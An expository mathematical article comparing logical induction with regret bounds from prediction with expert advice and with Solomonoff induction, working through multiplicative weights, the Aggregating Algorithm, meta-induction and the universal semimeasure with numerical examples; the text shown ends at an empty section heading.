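# Logical induction compared with regret bounds and Solomonoff induction

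## Forecasts, losses and bets: the ideas needed

Sequential prediction is the problem of forecasting one outcome after another, with each forecast fixed before its outcome arrives. Without assumptions about where the outcomes come from, a forecaster cannot sensibly aim to be right, because an opponent could always pick the outcome that makes the forecast worst. Theorists therefore judge a forecaster by whether it does about as well as every member of a large class of rivals.

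Prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning with roots in game theory, limits how much a forecaster's total loss can exceed that of any rival on a list. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, uses a single forecaster, the universal semimeasure, that does as well as every computable rival up to a constant. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) covers forecasts about mathematical claims and replaces the rival forecasters with gamblers. Its standard is that no gambler with moderate computing power can win unlimited money from the forecaster while risking only a limited amount.

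### Losses and regret

Take a forecaster who each day states a probability $p$ that some yes/no claim is true and later learns the answer, $y=1$ for yes and $y=0$ for no. To begin with, let the claim be that it will rain tomorrow. A loss function turns the forecast and the answer into a penalty. Squared loss is $(p-y)^2$. Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so $-\ln p$ after a yes and $-\ln(1-p)$ after a no. A forecast of 80% costs:

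- if it rains, 0.04 in squared loss and 0.22 in logarithmic loss;
- if it stays dry, 0.64 in squared loss and 1.61 in logarithmic loss.

Squared loss never exceeds 1, but logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Forecasting a 99.9% chance of rain before a dry day gives a loss of 6.9, and forecasting 100% gives an infinite loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses the common name "surprise" for this quantity. Logarithms turn products into sums, so a forecaster's total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole run of answers. If her total is 3 higher than a colleague's, she gave the actual run about a twentieth of the probability he did.

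A total loss means little on its own, since rain is harder to forecast in some places than in others. It needs a yardstick. An *expert* is a rival forecaster whose predictions the learner sees and against whom the learner is measured. The word implies no competence: an expert can be a meteorologist, a program or the rule "always say 30%". The *comparison class* is the set of rivals against which a guarantee holds. *Regret* against one expert is the forecaster's total loss minus that expert's total loss over the same days,

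$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_t,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(q_t,y_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss function and $q_t$ is the expert's forecast on day $t$. If the forecaster has lost 21 after a hundred days and the expert 18, the regret is 3. Against a bad expert it can be negative. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook, traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 and the name, probably, to John Milnor in the same year. Savage disliked the name, which he found "charged with emotion".

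Orabona's opening example applies to the rain forecaster. Suppose the comparison class contains every constant forecast from 0% to 100%, and each day the forecaster announces the fraction of past days on which it rained (50% on the first day). After $T$ days, her regret in squared loss against the best constant chosen in hindsight is at most $4+4\ln T$. This bound holds for every sequence of answers, even one chosen by an adversary who sees each forecast first.

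The proof compares the forecaster with an imaginary one who includes today's answer in today's average. The imaginary forecaster's total loss is no more than that of the best constant forecast. The real forecaster is one day behind, and because a single new answer barely moves a long average, the delay adds at most $4/t$ to her loss on day $t$. Summing $4/t$ over the days gives the logarithm in the bound. After 1,000 days the bound is about 32, or 0.03 a day; after a million days it is about 59, or 0.00006 a day. The adversary can still make her forecasts poor, but only on sequences where every constant forecast is nearly as poor. For an arbitrary finite list of experts, the standard algorithm is multiplicative weights, which averages the experts and shrinks the weight of those who do badly.

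### Claims that thinking could settle

The claims can also be mathematical. For example, on day $n$ the forecaster might face the sentence $\phi_n$, "the $10^n$-th decimal digit of pi is a 7". The sentence for day 100 is about a digit that nobody has computed. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), a blog post for mathematicians, begins with this digit. Most people would give each of its ten possible values a probability of about a tenth, although nothing about the digit is random and nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi.

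Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish logical uncertainty from ordinary ignorance using the example of a computer whose program we know. We might not know its output because a coin toss we did not see determined its input. This is ordinary ignorance, and we can resolve it only by looking at the coin. We are logically uncertain if we do not know the output because we have not worked out what the program does, which we can do by thinking.

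Standard probability theory rules out a forecast of 10% for $\phi_{100}$. Suppose $\phi_{100}$ is true. Then "1+1=2" logically implies it, meaning that the first cannot hold without the second. The laws of probability forbid giving a statement more probability than anything it implies, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of $\phi_{100}$ as of 1+1=2.

The betting argument for those laws has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookie who has computed the digit can sell a losing bet to anyone who hasn't, however sensible they are. Logical induction keeps the betting argument but limits the bookie's computing power and stakes. Yuan describes the result as a weak "no Dutch book" condition.

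Stating the restriction requires two notions from computer science. A function is *computable* if some program stops with the right output for every input, however long that takes. The digits of pi are computable, but many well-defined functions are not. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that several natural ways of giving coherent probabilities to all sentences of arithmetic are not computable.

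A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps on day $n$ stays below a constant times some fixed power of $n$. Exponential growth is much faster. At $n=100$, $n^2$ is 10,000 while $2^n$ is more than $10^{30}$. Writing down $\phi_n$ takes polynomial time, because the number $10^n$ has only $n+1$ digits. Known methods for finding out whether $\phi_n$ is true take a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to $10^n$. So the forecaster can state these claims long before she could check them. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time largely for mathematical convenience, and note that a stricter limit on the bettors would give "dumber" forecasters that run faster.

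### Prices, worlds and traders

The answers to mathematical claims come from a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that publishes proved sentences day by day and never withdraws one. Write $D_n$ for the finite set it has published by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. For the digits of pi, a cruder process that computes one digit a day, in order, is enough. It publishes $\phi_3$ or its negation on day 1,000, and $\phi_{100}$ or its negation on day $10^{100}$. *Settlement* is the day on which the process fixes the truth value of a sentence someone has bet on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes the forecaster's task as anticipating what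 the process will prove or disprove, well before it does so.

The forecaster's probabilities are also prices. A *share* in $\phi$ is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise, and $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ is its price on day $n$. The forecaster has to buy or sell at that price in whatever quantity a customer wants. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a customer who buys four shares in "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three in "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The customer pays a net 2.47 dollars. Every trade, including this one, is worth zero at the day's own prices, so the customer profits only if the deductive process later shows that the prices were wrong.

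A *trader* is a betting strategy that, each day, turns the prices so far into a list of purchases and sales. The amounts must vary continuously with the prices because some sentences refer to their own prices. Let $\chi$ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys $\chi$ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above trades at every price, so no price can balance his orders. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must trade nothing at some price in between, and the forecaster can choose that price. A commenter under Yuan's post explains that a trader who wants to switch sides at 60% has to switch gradually over a small interval around 60%.

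While the claims are still open, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every *plausible world*. A world assigns true or false to each sentence, and it is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It need not satisfy any other mathematical rules. Under the digit-a-day process, the thousandth digit is a 7 in some plausible worlds on day 999 and not in others, though arithmetic allows only one answer. In some worlds it is both a 7 and an 8, because nothing published so far rules this out.

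If $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ is the trader's deal on day $i$, cash included, his worth on day $n$ in world $\mathbb{W}$ is $\mathbb{W}\big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\big)$. He *exploits* the market if these numbers, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below and unbounded above. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the process publishes the sentence, he is down 50 cents per share in the worst plausible world. From publication on, he has made 50 cents per share in every plausible world, including on the shares he bought earlier. His worth is therefore bounded below and unbounded above, so he exploits the market.

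Both halves of the definition are needed. If the process never settled the sentence, the same purchases would show growing gains in worlds where it is true and growing losses in worlds where it is false, so they would not count as exploitation. A trader can sometimes profit without a payout, however. Suppose the process publishes "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but never decides either part. A trader who buys ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, spends 5 dollars on a portfolio worth at least 10 dollars in every world that remains. If he can keep buying at those prices, he exploits the market even though none of his shares is ever settled.

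The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. In symbols, for every polynomial-time trader $\overline{T}$,

$$\inf_{n,\mathbb{W}}\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)>-\infty\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sup_{n,\mathbb{W}}\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)<\infty,$$

where $\mathbb{W}$ runs over the worlds plausible on day $n$. A trader with limited risk has limited winnings. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable prices of this kind exist for every deductive process, by way of an algorithm they call LIA.

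### What to ask of a guarantee

We can compare guarantees as different as a regret bound and the logical induction criterion by asking which rivals each guarantee holds against, what quantity it limits, and whether we can write down its constants before the data arrive or know only that they exist.

For the forecaster who announces the running average, the rivals are the constant forecasts, the quantity is total squared loss, and both constants are 4. This is an *explicit bound*, meaning that its constants are available in advance. For a forecaster who satisfies the logical induction criterion, the rivals are polynomial-time traders and the quantity is their worth in plausible worlds. Each trader with limited risk has an upper limit on his winnings, but the definition does not specify that limit, which may differ between traders.

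We can have an explicit bound on a forecaster's total error without knowing when its forecasts become good. Suppose someone proves that a certain forecaster will land on the wrong side of 50% at most ten times. This is a *cumulative bound*, a limit on total error over all rounds. The proof allows all ten errors to fall on the first ten days, but it also allows the tenth to fall on day $10^{100}$ or any later day. The bound therefore doesn't provide a *convergence rate*, a function that gives, for any chosen tolerance, a time after which the error stays below it.

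The same gap appears with finer measures of error. If the squared errors add up to at most 0.5 over all time, then at most 50 days can have an error of 0.1 or more, since each such day adds at least 0.01 to the total. But this doesn't determine which days those are. A convergence rate also doesn't imply a finite total. An error of exactly $1/n$ on day $n$ stays below any tolerance $\varepsilon$ after day $1/\varepsilon$, but the errors add up to infinity. The regret bound $4+4\ln T$ falls between these cases. It gives a deadline by which the forecaster's *average* excess loss must fall below any given tolerance, but no deadline for her forecast on any particular day.

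A guarantee is weaker still when its constant is only known to exist. If a forecaster is said to err finitely often, with no limit given on the number of errors, any finite record is consistent with the claim, so no amount of observation could refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the properties they prove hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". For instance, they show that the price of "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents if the digits really are hard to predict, but they don't give a day by which the price must be close.

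## The case for regret bounds that hold at every horizon

Classical statistics assumes that a sequence of outcomes comes from a random process whose properties stay the same over time. A statistician can then estimate the process from past data and judge a forecasting rule by its expected loss. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), a textbook on expert advice, drops this assumption. The outcomes may come from a fixed rule, from chance, or from an opponent who adapts to the forecaster, and the forecaster is judged by regret instead of expected loss. The approach goes back to David Blackwell and James Hannan in the 1950s. Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Vladimir Vovk were among those who brought it into machine learning around 1990.

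*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997), which describes its own position as "extreme", explains why a guarantee is possible on these terms. Most sequences of rainy and dry days look random to the forecaster, and on those she will do no better than guessing. But as long as there aren't too many experts, those sequences look random to them too, so she falls only a little behind. She could fall far behind when a sequence has a pattern that one expert exploits, so she has to find out quickly who is doing well and copy him. She doesn't need to know how he does it, so if one of the experts were a Wall Street trader with inside information, she would do almost as well as he does.

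With an explicit regret bound, a forecaster knows before the first day how far behind the best expert she could be on day 10,000. If she ever falls further behind than the bound allows, the program or the proof contains a mistake.

### Multiplicative weights

Suppose sixteen experts answer yes or no each day, and one of them is never wrong, but the forecaster doesn't know which. She can follow the majority of those who have not yet made a mistake. Whenever this majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts drop out, so she makes at most four mistakes. With $N$ experts, she makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes.

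If no expert is perfect, this rule may end up expelling everybody. The weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth instead multiplies the weight of a mistaken expert by some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and follows the side with more weight. If the best expert makes $m^*$ mistakes, the algorithm makes at most

$$\frac{\log_2 N+m^*\log_2(1/\beta)}{\log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

With sixteen experts, $\beta=1/2$ and ten mistakes by the best expert, the bound is 33 mistakes. The number of days doesn't appear in the formula, but the factor on $m^*$ is above 2 for every choice of $\beta$, so the regret can still grow without limit. A forecaster who must commit to yes or no by a fixed rule cannot avoid this growth. If one expert always says yes and another always says no, an opponent who knows the forecaster's rule can make her wrong every day, while one of the two experts is wrong on at most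 half of the days.

Forecasting probabilities gets rid of the extra factor. In the multiplicative weights algorithm (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's name is the exponentially weighted average forecaster), expert $i$ has weight $w_{i,t}=e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$ after $t$ days. Here $L_{i,t}$ is his total loss so far and $\eta>0$ is a number called the learning rate. Everyone starts with weight 1, and a loss of $\ell$ multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$. The forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts $q_{i,t}$:

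$$p_t=\frac{\sum_i w_{i,t-1}\,q_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_{i,t-1}}.$$

The regret bound requires losses to lie between 0 and 1 and to be convex in the forecast, which means that the loss of an average of several forecasts is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared loss and absolute loss, $|p-y|$, meet both conditions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the bound by finding upper and lower limits on the total weight $W_t=\sum_i w_{i,t}$, which starts at $W_0=N$.

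The limit from below is easy, because the total is at least as large as any one expert's weight. For every expert $i$,

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\ge\;-\eta L_{i,T}-\ln N.$$

For the limit from above, imagine drawing an expert at random each day, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and let $X$ be his loss that day. The total weight then shrinks by the factor $W_t/W_{t-1}=\mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta X}]$. Hoeffding's lemma is an inequality for random quantities between 0 and 1:

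$$\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta X}\big]\;\le\;-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

By convexity, the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is at least the forecaster's own loss $\ell(p_t,y_t)$. Replacing one by the other and adding up the days gives

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\le\;-\eta\sum_{t=1}^T\ell(p_t,y_t)+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one. Putting them together and dividing by $\eta$ gives, for every expert and every sequence of answers,

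$$R_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

When $\eta$ is small, the weights move away from bad experts slowly, which makes the first term large. The second term grows with $\eta$ because the forecaster overreacts more to a few lucky or unlucky days. The bound is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$.

For sixteen experts and 10,000 days, $\eta$ is about 0.047 and each term is about 59. The forecaster's total loss therefore exceeds the best expert's by at most 118, or 0.012 a day. With a million experts instead of sixteen, the bound rises only to 263. With sixteen experts and a million days, it is 1,177, ten times as much in total but a tenth as much per day.

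This choice of $\eta$ requires her to know $T$ in advance. One remedy is to restart the algorithm in periods that double in length, with a suitable $\eta$ for each, which makes the bound 3.41 times as large. It is cheaper to let the learning rate fall as $\eta_t=\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the regret is then at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{8}}$$

for all $T$ at once. In the example this is 236 instead of 118. The forecaster pays a factor of two for not knowing when she will stop.

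### Is the square root necessary?

For absolute loss, the constant in the regret bound $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ cannot be improved in general. Suppose fair coin tosses decide each day's answer and also produce the lists of zeros and ones that serve as sixteen experts. Over 10,000 days, any forecaster has an expected loss of 5,000, even if she has read all the lists beforehand. Each expert also has an expected loss of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. But regret compares her with the best expert, chosen afterwards, who should finish about 88 ahead (1.77 standard deviations) by luck alone. Since the average regret over all coin sequences is about 88, every forecasting method has a regret at least that large on some sequence. As the numbers of experts and days grow, the ratio between this lower bound and $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ approaches 1.

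Regret bounds can be tighter on easier sequences. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a choice of $\eta$ that keeps the regret below $\sqrt{2L^*\ln N}+\ln N$ if the forecaster knows the best expert's total loss, $L^*$, in advance. For $L^*=100$ and sixteen experts, this bound is about 26, however many days the best expert takes to lose 100. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, describes another easy case, in which the experts' daily losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The regret from copying the expert with the best record so far then stops growing, and many algorithms with worst-case guarantees do worse. On other sequences, the copying rule's regret grows in proportion to $T$. Ortner reports that a version of multiplicative weights with an adaptive learning rate does as well as possible on a range of cases between these extremes.

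### Losses under which regret stops growing

Only the term $\eta T/8$ makes the bound grow with time, and it comes from Hoeffding's lemma. Logarithmic loss allows a proof without the lemma. Let the experts start with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and set $\eta=1$. Since $e^{-\ell}$ is now the probability that an expert gave to the day's answer, the total weight shrinks each day by exactly the probability that the mixture forecaster gave to that answer. After $T$ days the total weight is therefore the probability that the mixture gave to the whole run of answers. If $P_i$ is the probability that expert $i$ gave to it, then

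$$W_T=\sum_j w_jP_j\;\ge\;w_iP_i,$$

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives $R_T\le\ln(1/w_i)$. Sixteen experts with equal weights cost at most 2.77, whether the forecaster goes on for a week or for a million years.

Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, point out that the mixture competes only with each single expert, not with fixed blends of them. If two experts take turns at being badly wrong, a constant half-and-half blend can do far better than either. The bound also doesn't limit swap regret, the amount by which a forecaster could have reduced her loss by systematically replacing some of her forecasts. Known methods that achieve logarithmic regret against every blend are slow when there are many experts. The algorithm in *Soft-Bayes* takes time proportional to the number of experts each day, and its regret against blends is of order $\sqrt{NT\ln N}$.

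Squared loss also has a bound without $T$. The weighted average achieves $2\ln(1/w_i)$ if $\eta=1/2$. Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm improves this to $\tfrac12\ln(1/w_i)$ for yes/no answers by using $\eta=2$ and a different way of combining the forecasts. Each day it works out an allowance for each possible answer $y$,

$$A_t(y)=-\tfrac12\ln\sum_i v_{i,t}\,e^{-2(q_{i,t}-y)^2},$$

where $v_{i,t}$ are the current weights, scaled to add up to 1. It then chooses a forecast whose squared loss stays within the allowance whichever answer arrives, so that $p_t^2\le A_t(0)$ and $(1-p_t)^2\le A_t(1)$.

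Suppose two experts with equal weights forecast 0% and 50%. The allowances are 0.110 for a no and 0.496 for a yes. The plain average, 25%, would lose 0.5625 after a yes, which exceeds the allowance. Any forecast between 29.6% and 33.1% stays within both allowances. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice*, give a simplified proof that under squared loss such a forecast always exists at $\eta=2$, and show that this can fail at any higher rate. The regret bound follows from adding up the allowances. The allowance for the actual answer equals $-\tfrac12\ln(W_t/W_{t-1})$, so the sum is $-\tfrac12\ln W_T$. Since $W_T$ is at least expert $i$'s remaining weight, this sum is at most $L_{i,T}+\tfrac12\ln(1/w_i)$.

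The differences between the losses are large, as the bounds for sixteen equally weighted experts show:

| Loss and algorithm | Bound on regret | After 10,000 days | After 1,000,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, multiplicative weights tuned to $T$ | $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ | 118 | 1,177 |
| Logarithmic, mixture with $\eta=1$ | $\ln N$ | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Squared, Aggregating Algorithm | $\tfrac12\ln N$ | 1.39 | 1.39 |

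When experts forecast a fair coin under absolute loss, every forecast between 0% and 100% has the same expected loss, one half. Forecasting only 0% or 100% therefore doesn't raise an expert's expected loss, and out of sixteen experts who do this, one will probably come out well ahead by luck. Under squared loss, a forecast of 50% loses 0.25 a day, while these experts lose 0.5 a day on average. After 10,000 days, each can expect to be 2,500 behind a forecaster who always says 50%, and a lucky run worth 88 would make up little of that.

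Haussler and colleagues generalize this result. If, for some probability of a yes, two different forecasts are equally good and no other is better, then the worst-case regret grows at least like $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. If the best forecast is always unique, and the shape of the loss function meets some further conditions, the worst-case regret is a constant times $\ln N$. They also prove that the constants 1 for logarithmic loss and 1/2 for squared loss are the best possible when there are many experts and many days.

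### Infinitely many experts

These bounds depend only on the starting weight of the expert being compared, so the list of experts can be infinite. If expert number $k$ starts with weight $w_k=1/(k(k+1))$, the weights add up to 1, and the regret against the millionth expert is at most 27.6 in logarithmic loss and 13.8 in squared loss. No single constant bounds the regret against every expert, but the forecaster can calculate a constant for each one in advance.

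A continuous comparison class, such as all constant forecasts from 0% to 100%, can't be listed. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, describe Jorma Rissanen's solution, which is to use a grid of constants instead. Over $T$ days, a grid with a spacing of about $1/\sqrt T$ does nearly as well as the continuum. The grid has about $\sqrt T$ experts, so the regret in logarithmic loss is roughly $\tfrac12\ln T$, which grows very slowly with time.

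Because programs can be listed, these tools yield a forecaster that competes with every polynomial-time forecaster, under an explicit bound. The construction pairs each program with each whole number $c$ and stops the program on day $n$ after $c\,n^c$ steps. If the program has not produced a forecast by then, its forecast counts as 50%. Every polynomial-time forecaster is on this list, paired with a large enough $c$. Nobody has to decide which programs run in polynomial time, because the step limit ensures that they all do.

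Nobody can run an infinite list of programs in a day, so expert $k$ joins on day $k$. Until then he needs some forecast for the accounts. Orseau and colleagues describe a convenient device from the literature on "sleeping" experts, which is to treat an absent expert as if he forecast whatever the mixture forecasts. The regret against him then stays at zero while he is away, and he arrives with his starting weight intact. With the Aggregating Algorithm and squared loss, the regret from day $k$ onwards is at most $\tfrac12\ln(k(k+1))$. On each of the $k-1$ days before that, the mixture could really have lost at most 1 more than he would have. For every horizon $T$, therefore,

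$$R_T\;\le\;(k-1)+\tfrac12\ln\big(k(k+1)\big).$$

For the thousandth program on the list, the bound is 1,006, and nearly all of it comes from the wait. Logarithmic loss has no daily maximum, so with that loss the constant forecast of 50% should come first on the list to keep losses small in the early days. The corresponding bound is $k\ln2+\ln(k(k+1))$, or 707 for the thousandth program.

The constants are explicit but can be very large. A program and clock that take 800 bits to write may be near place $2^{800}$ in the list, which makes the bound useless at any horizon anyone will reach. The forecaster could instead admit every entry of up to $t$ bits on day $t$, with starting weights that halve with each extra bit. The wait then falls to about 800 days and the weight term to about 277, but she may have to run $2^t$ programs on day $t$.

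Whatever the schedule, the mixture cannot run in polynomial time. If it did, another polynomial-time forecaster could run it each day and assign probability 1 to whichever answer the mixture gave the lower probability. If that answer is always correct, this forecaster loses nothing and the mixture loses at least 0.25 a day, which contradicts the bound. The bound also assumes that each answer arrives before the next forecast, as it does for daily rain forecasts but not for most mathematical claims.

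### Meta-induction

David Hume argued that we cannot justify induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, without already relying on it. In a 2019 book, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz bases an answer on regret bounds. As Ortner explains, a justification that assumed a fixed probability distribution behind the data would presuppose a world suited to induction. The bound for multiplicative weights holds even in worlds that are not. Schurz therefore treats rival methods of prediction as experts and recommends a "meta-inductive" method that weights them by their past success. Its average regret against the best of them goes to zero whatever the world is like. The weights shift towards the methods with the best record, whether those are the inductive methods of scientists or the predictions of a clairvoyant.

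This argument defends a method for choosing among methods, but that method has trouble with predictions that aren't numbers. If one expert predicts that the next bird will be a crow and another predicts a sparrow, the forecaster can't average the two predictions. The forecaster can pick an expert at random according to the weights, but Ortner thinks that a source of independent random numbers may be too much to assume here, and that random choice between hypotheses looks unnatural as an account of science. He prefers weighted majority, which needs no randomness, but its bound for yes/no predictions again includes a factor of two on the best expert's mistakes. Someone also has to choose the loss function and how to code events as numbers, and in Ortner's view a good choice depends on prior knowledge about the data.

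A more serious limit is that the bound only compares the algorithm with the experts, who may all be bad. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate for 10,000 days, and the only experts are one who always forecasts 100% and one who always forecasts 0%. Each has a total squared loss of 5,000. Multiplicative weights, with the learning rate from the earlier example, forecasts between 50% and 51.2% every day and has a total loss of about 2,560. Its regret is about −2,440, yet it never learns the simple alternating pattern. Ortner describes such algorithms as less about learning than about "keeping track of the current best expert".

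The obvious response is to add experts, which helps with every pattern that one of them can find. For example, the list of polynomial-time forecasters includes the rule "the opposite of yesterday", and a mixture over that list would eventually follow it. But if every forecaster on the list predicts badly, the mixture can satisfy its regret bound and still predict badly. Meta-induction therefore gives us a reason to rely on the most successful methods we have, but no reason to expect any of them to keep succeeding.

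## The case for dominating every computable predictor

Solomonoff addressed the problem of a poor list of experts by including every computable predictor. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, defends this approach as a combination of old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the data, and Occam's razor favours the simple ones. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the explanations that predicted the data well.

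An explanation here is a *measure*, a rule $\mu$ that gives every finite binary string $x$ the probability $\mu(x)$ that the sequence of answers begins with $x$. A string's probability is divided between its two continuations, so $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$, and the forecast of a 1 after $x$ is $\mu(x1)/\mu(x)$. Every forecaster defines a measure, because multiplying the probabilities she gives to the successive digits of $x$ yields $\mu(x)$. A computable measure can therefore describe either the process that generates the data or an expert who only predicts them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, distinguishes these readings. The first assumes that nature follows a computable law, while the second assumes only that rival forecasters use algorithms.

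### The universal semimeasure

The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\mu$ on a fixed universal computer called the reference machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it, while a typical run of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Hutter gives each hypothesis a starting weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

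To average over all computable measures, we would need a list of them, and no program can produce one. Some programs supply probabilities for a while and then get stuck on a string, and no general method can weed them out. Around 1970 Leonid Levin solved this by keeping them. In his version, each program supplies lower estimates of its probabilities, which it may raise as it runs but never reduce. A program that gets stuck leaves some probability undistributed, so its values satisfy only $\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x)$. Such a $\nu$ is a *lower-semicomputable semimeasure*. A program can list all of these, and the *universal semimeasure* is their weighted sum:

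$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

$M$ is itself lower-semicomputable, so it belongs to the class that it averages.

We can also arrive at $M$ by running a universal computer on coin tosses instead of a chosen program. The probability that the output begins with $x$ equals $M(x)$ up to a constant factor. The tosses produce any given program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so strings with short programs are likely outputs. Some programs print $x$ and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. These programs contribute to $M(x)$ but not to $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, which is why $M$ is only a semimeasure. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* turns $M$ into a measure by dividing the two forecasts for each day by their sum. This never lowers the probability of a string, so the bounds that follow also hold for the normalized version.

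### Dominance and Solomonoff's bound

None of the terms in the sum is negative, and one of them is $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. For every computable measure $\mu$ and every string $x$, therefore,

$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

This is *dominance*, and that one line is the whole proof. The coin-toss definition of $M$ adds a constant factor that doesn't depend on $x$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

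$$-\ln M(x)-\big(-\ln\mu(x)\big)\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln2.$$

The left side is the regret of $M$ against $\mu$ in logarithmic loss, so the inequality is the mixture bound $\ln(1/w)$ with $w=2^{-K(\mu)}$. It holds for every sequence and at every horizon. Against an expert of 100 bits, the regret never exceeds 69.3. If a 100-bit program generates the data, some expert has no loss. $M$ can then give the correct digit a probability of 50% or less on at most 100 days, since each such day adds at least $\ln2$ to its loss.

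The mixture of all polynomial-time forecasters is computable, so $M$ dominates it. $M$ also dominates Laplace's rule, a variant of the running average that forecasts a 1 with probability $(a+1)/(n+2)$ after $a$ ones in $n$ days. Hutter uses this to extend the argument to some data that no program could generate, such as tosses of a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. Laplace's rule does well on every coin, and $M$'s loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant.

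Solomonoff's bound of 1978 applies when $\mu$ really does generate the data. Let $a_t$ be the probability of a 1 on day $t$ according to $\mu$, and $b_t$ the forecast of the repaired $M$. The logarithm of $\mu(x)/M(x)$ splits into one term for each day. For the repaired $M$, the expected value of the term for day $t$, given the past, is the relative entropy

$$d_t=a_t\ln\frac{a_t}{b_t}+(1-a_t)\ln\frac{1-a_t}{1-b_t}.$$

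Dominance limits the expected sum of these terms to $K(\mu)\ln2$. Pinsker's inequality states that $d_t\ge2(a_t-b_t)^2$. Together they give

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(a_t-b_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{K(\mu)\ln2}{2}.$$

For $K(\mu)=100$, the total expected squared error is at most about 34.7, so the expected number of days with an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 3,466.

Solomonoff's bound is also a regret bound. If an answer is 1 with probability $a$, forecasting $b$ instead of $a$ raises the expected squared loss by exactly $(a-b)^2$. The bound therefore limits the expected regret in squared loss to $\tfrac12\ln(1/w)$, the same limit that the Aggregating Algorithm guarantees on every sequence.

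A finite sum of squared differences does not by itself rule out infinitely many mistakes. Suppose a guesser who knows $\mu$ errs with probability $1/n^2$ on day $n$, and a second guesser, who uses $M$, errs with probability $1/n$. The squared differences between these probabilities have a finite sum, but in expectation the first guesser makes fewer than two errors in total and the second makes infinitely many. Hutter proves in *New Error Bounds* that this cannot happen. If the first guesser has $E$ expected errors and $H$ is the expected sum of the relative entropies, the second has fewer than $H+\sqrt{2EH}$ additional expected errors. With $H=69.3$ and $E=1{,}000$, the excess is below 442.

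### The reference machine and the timing of errors

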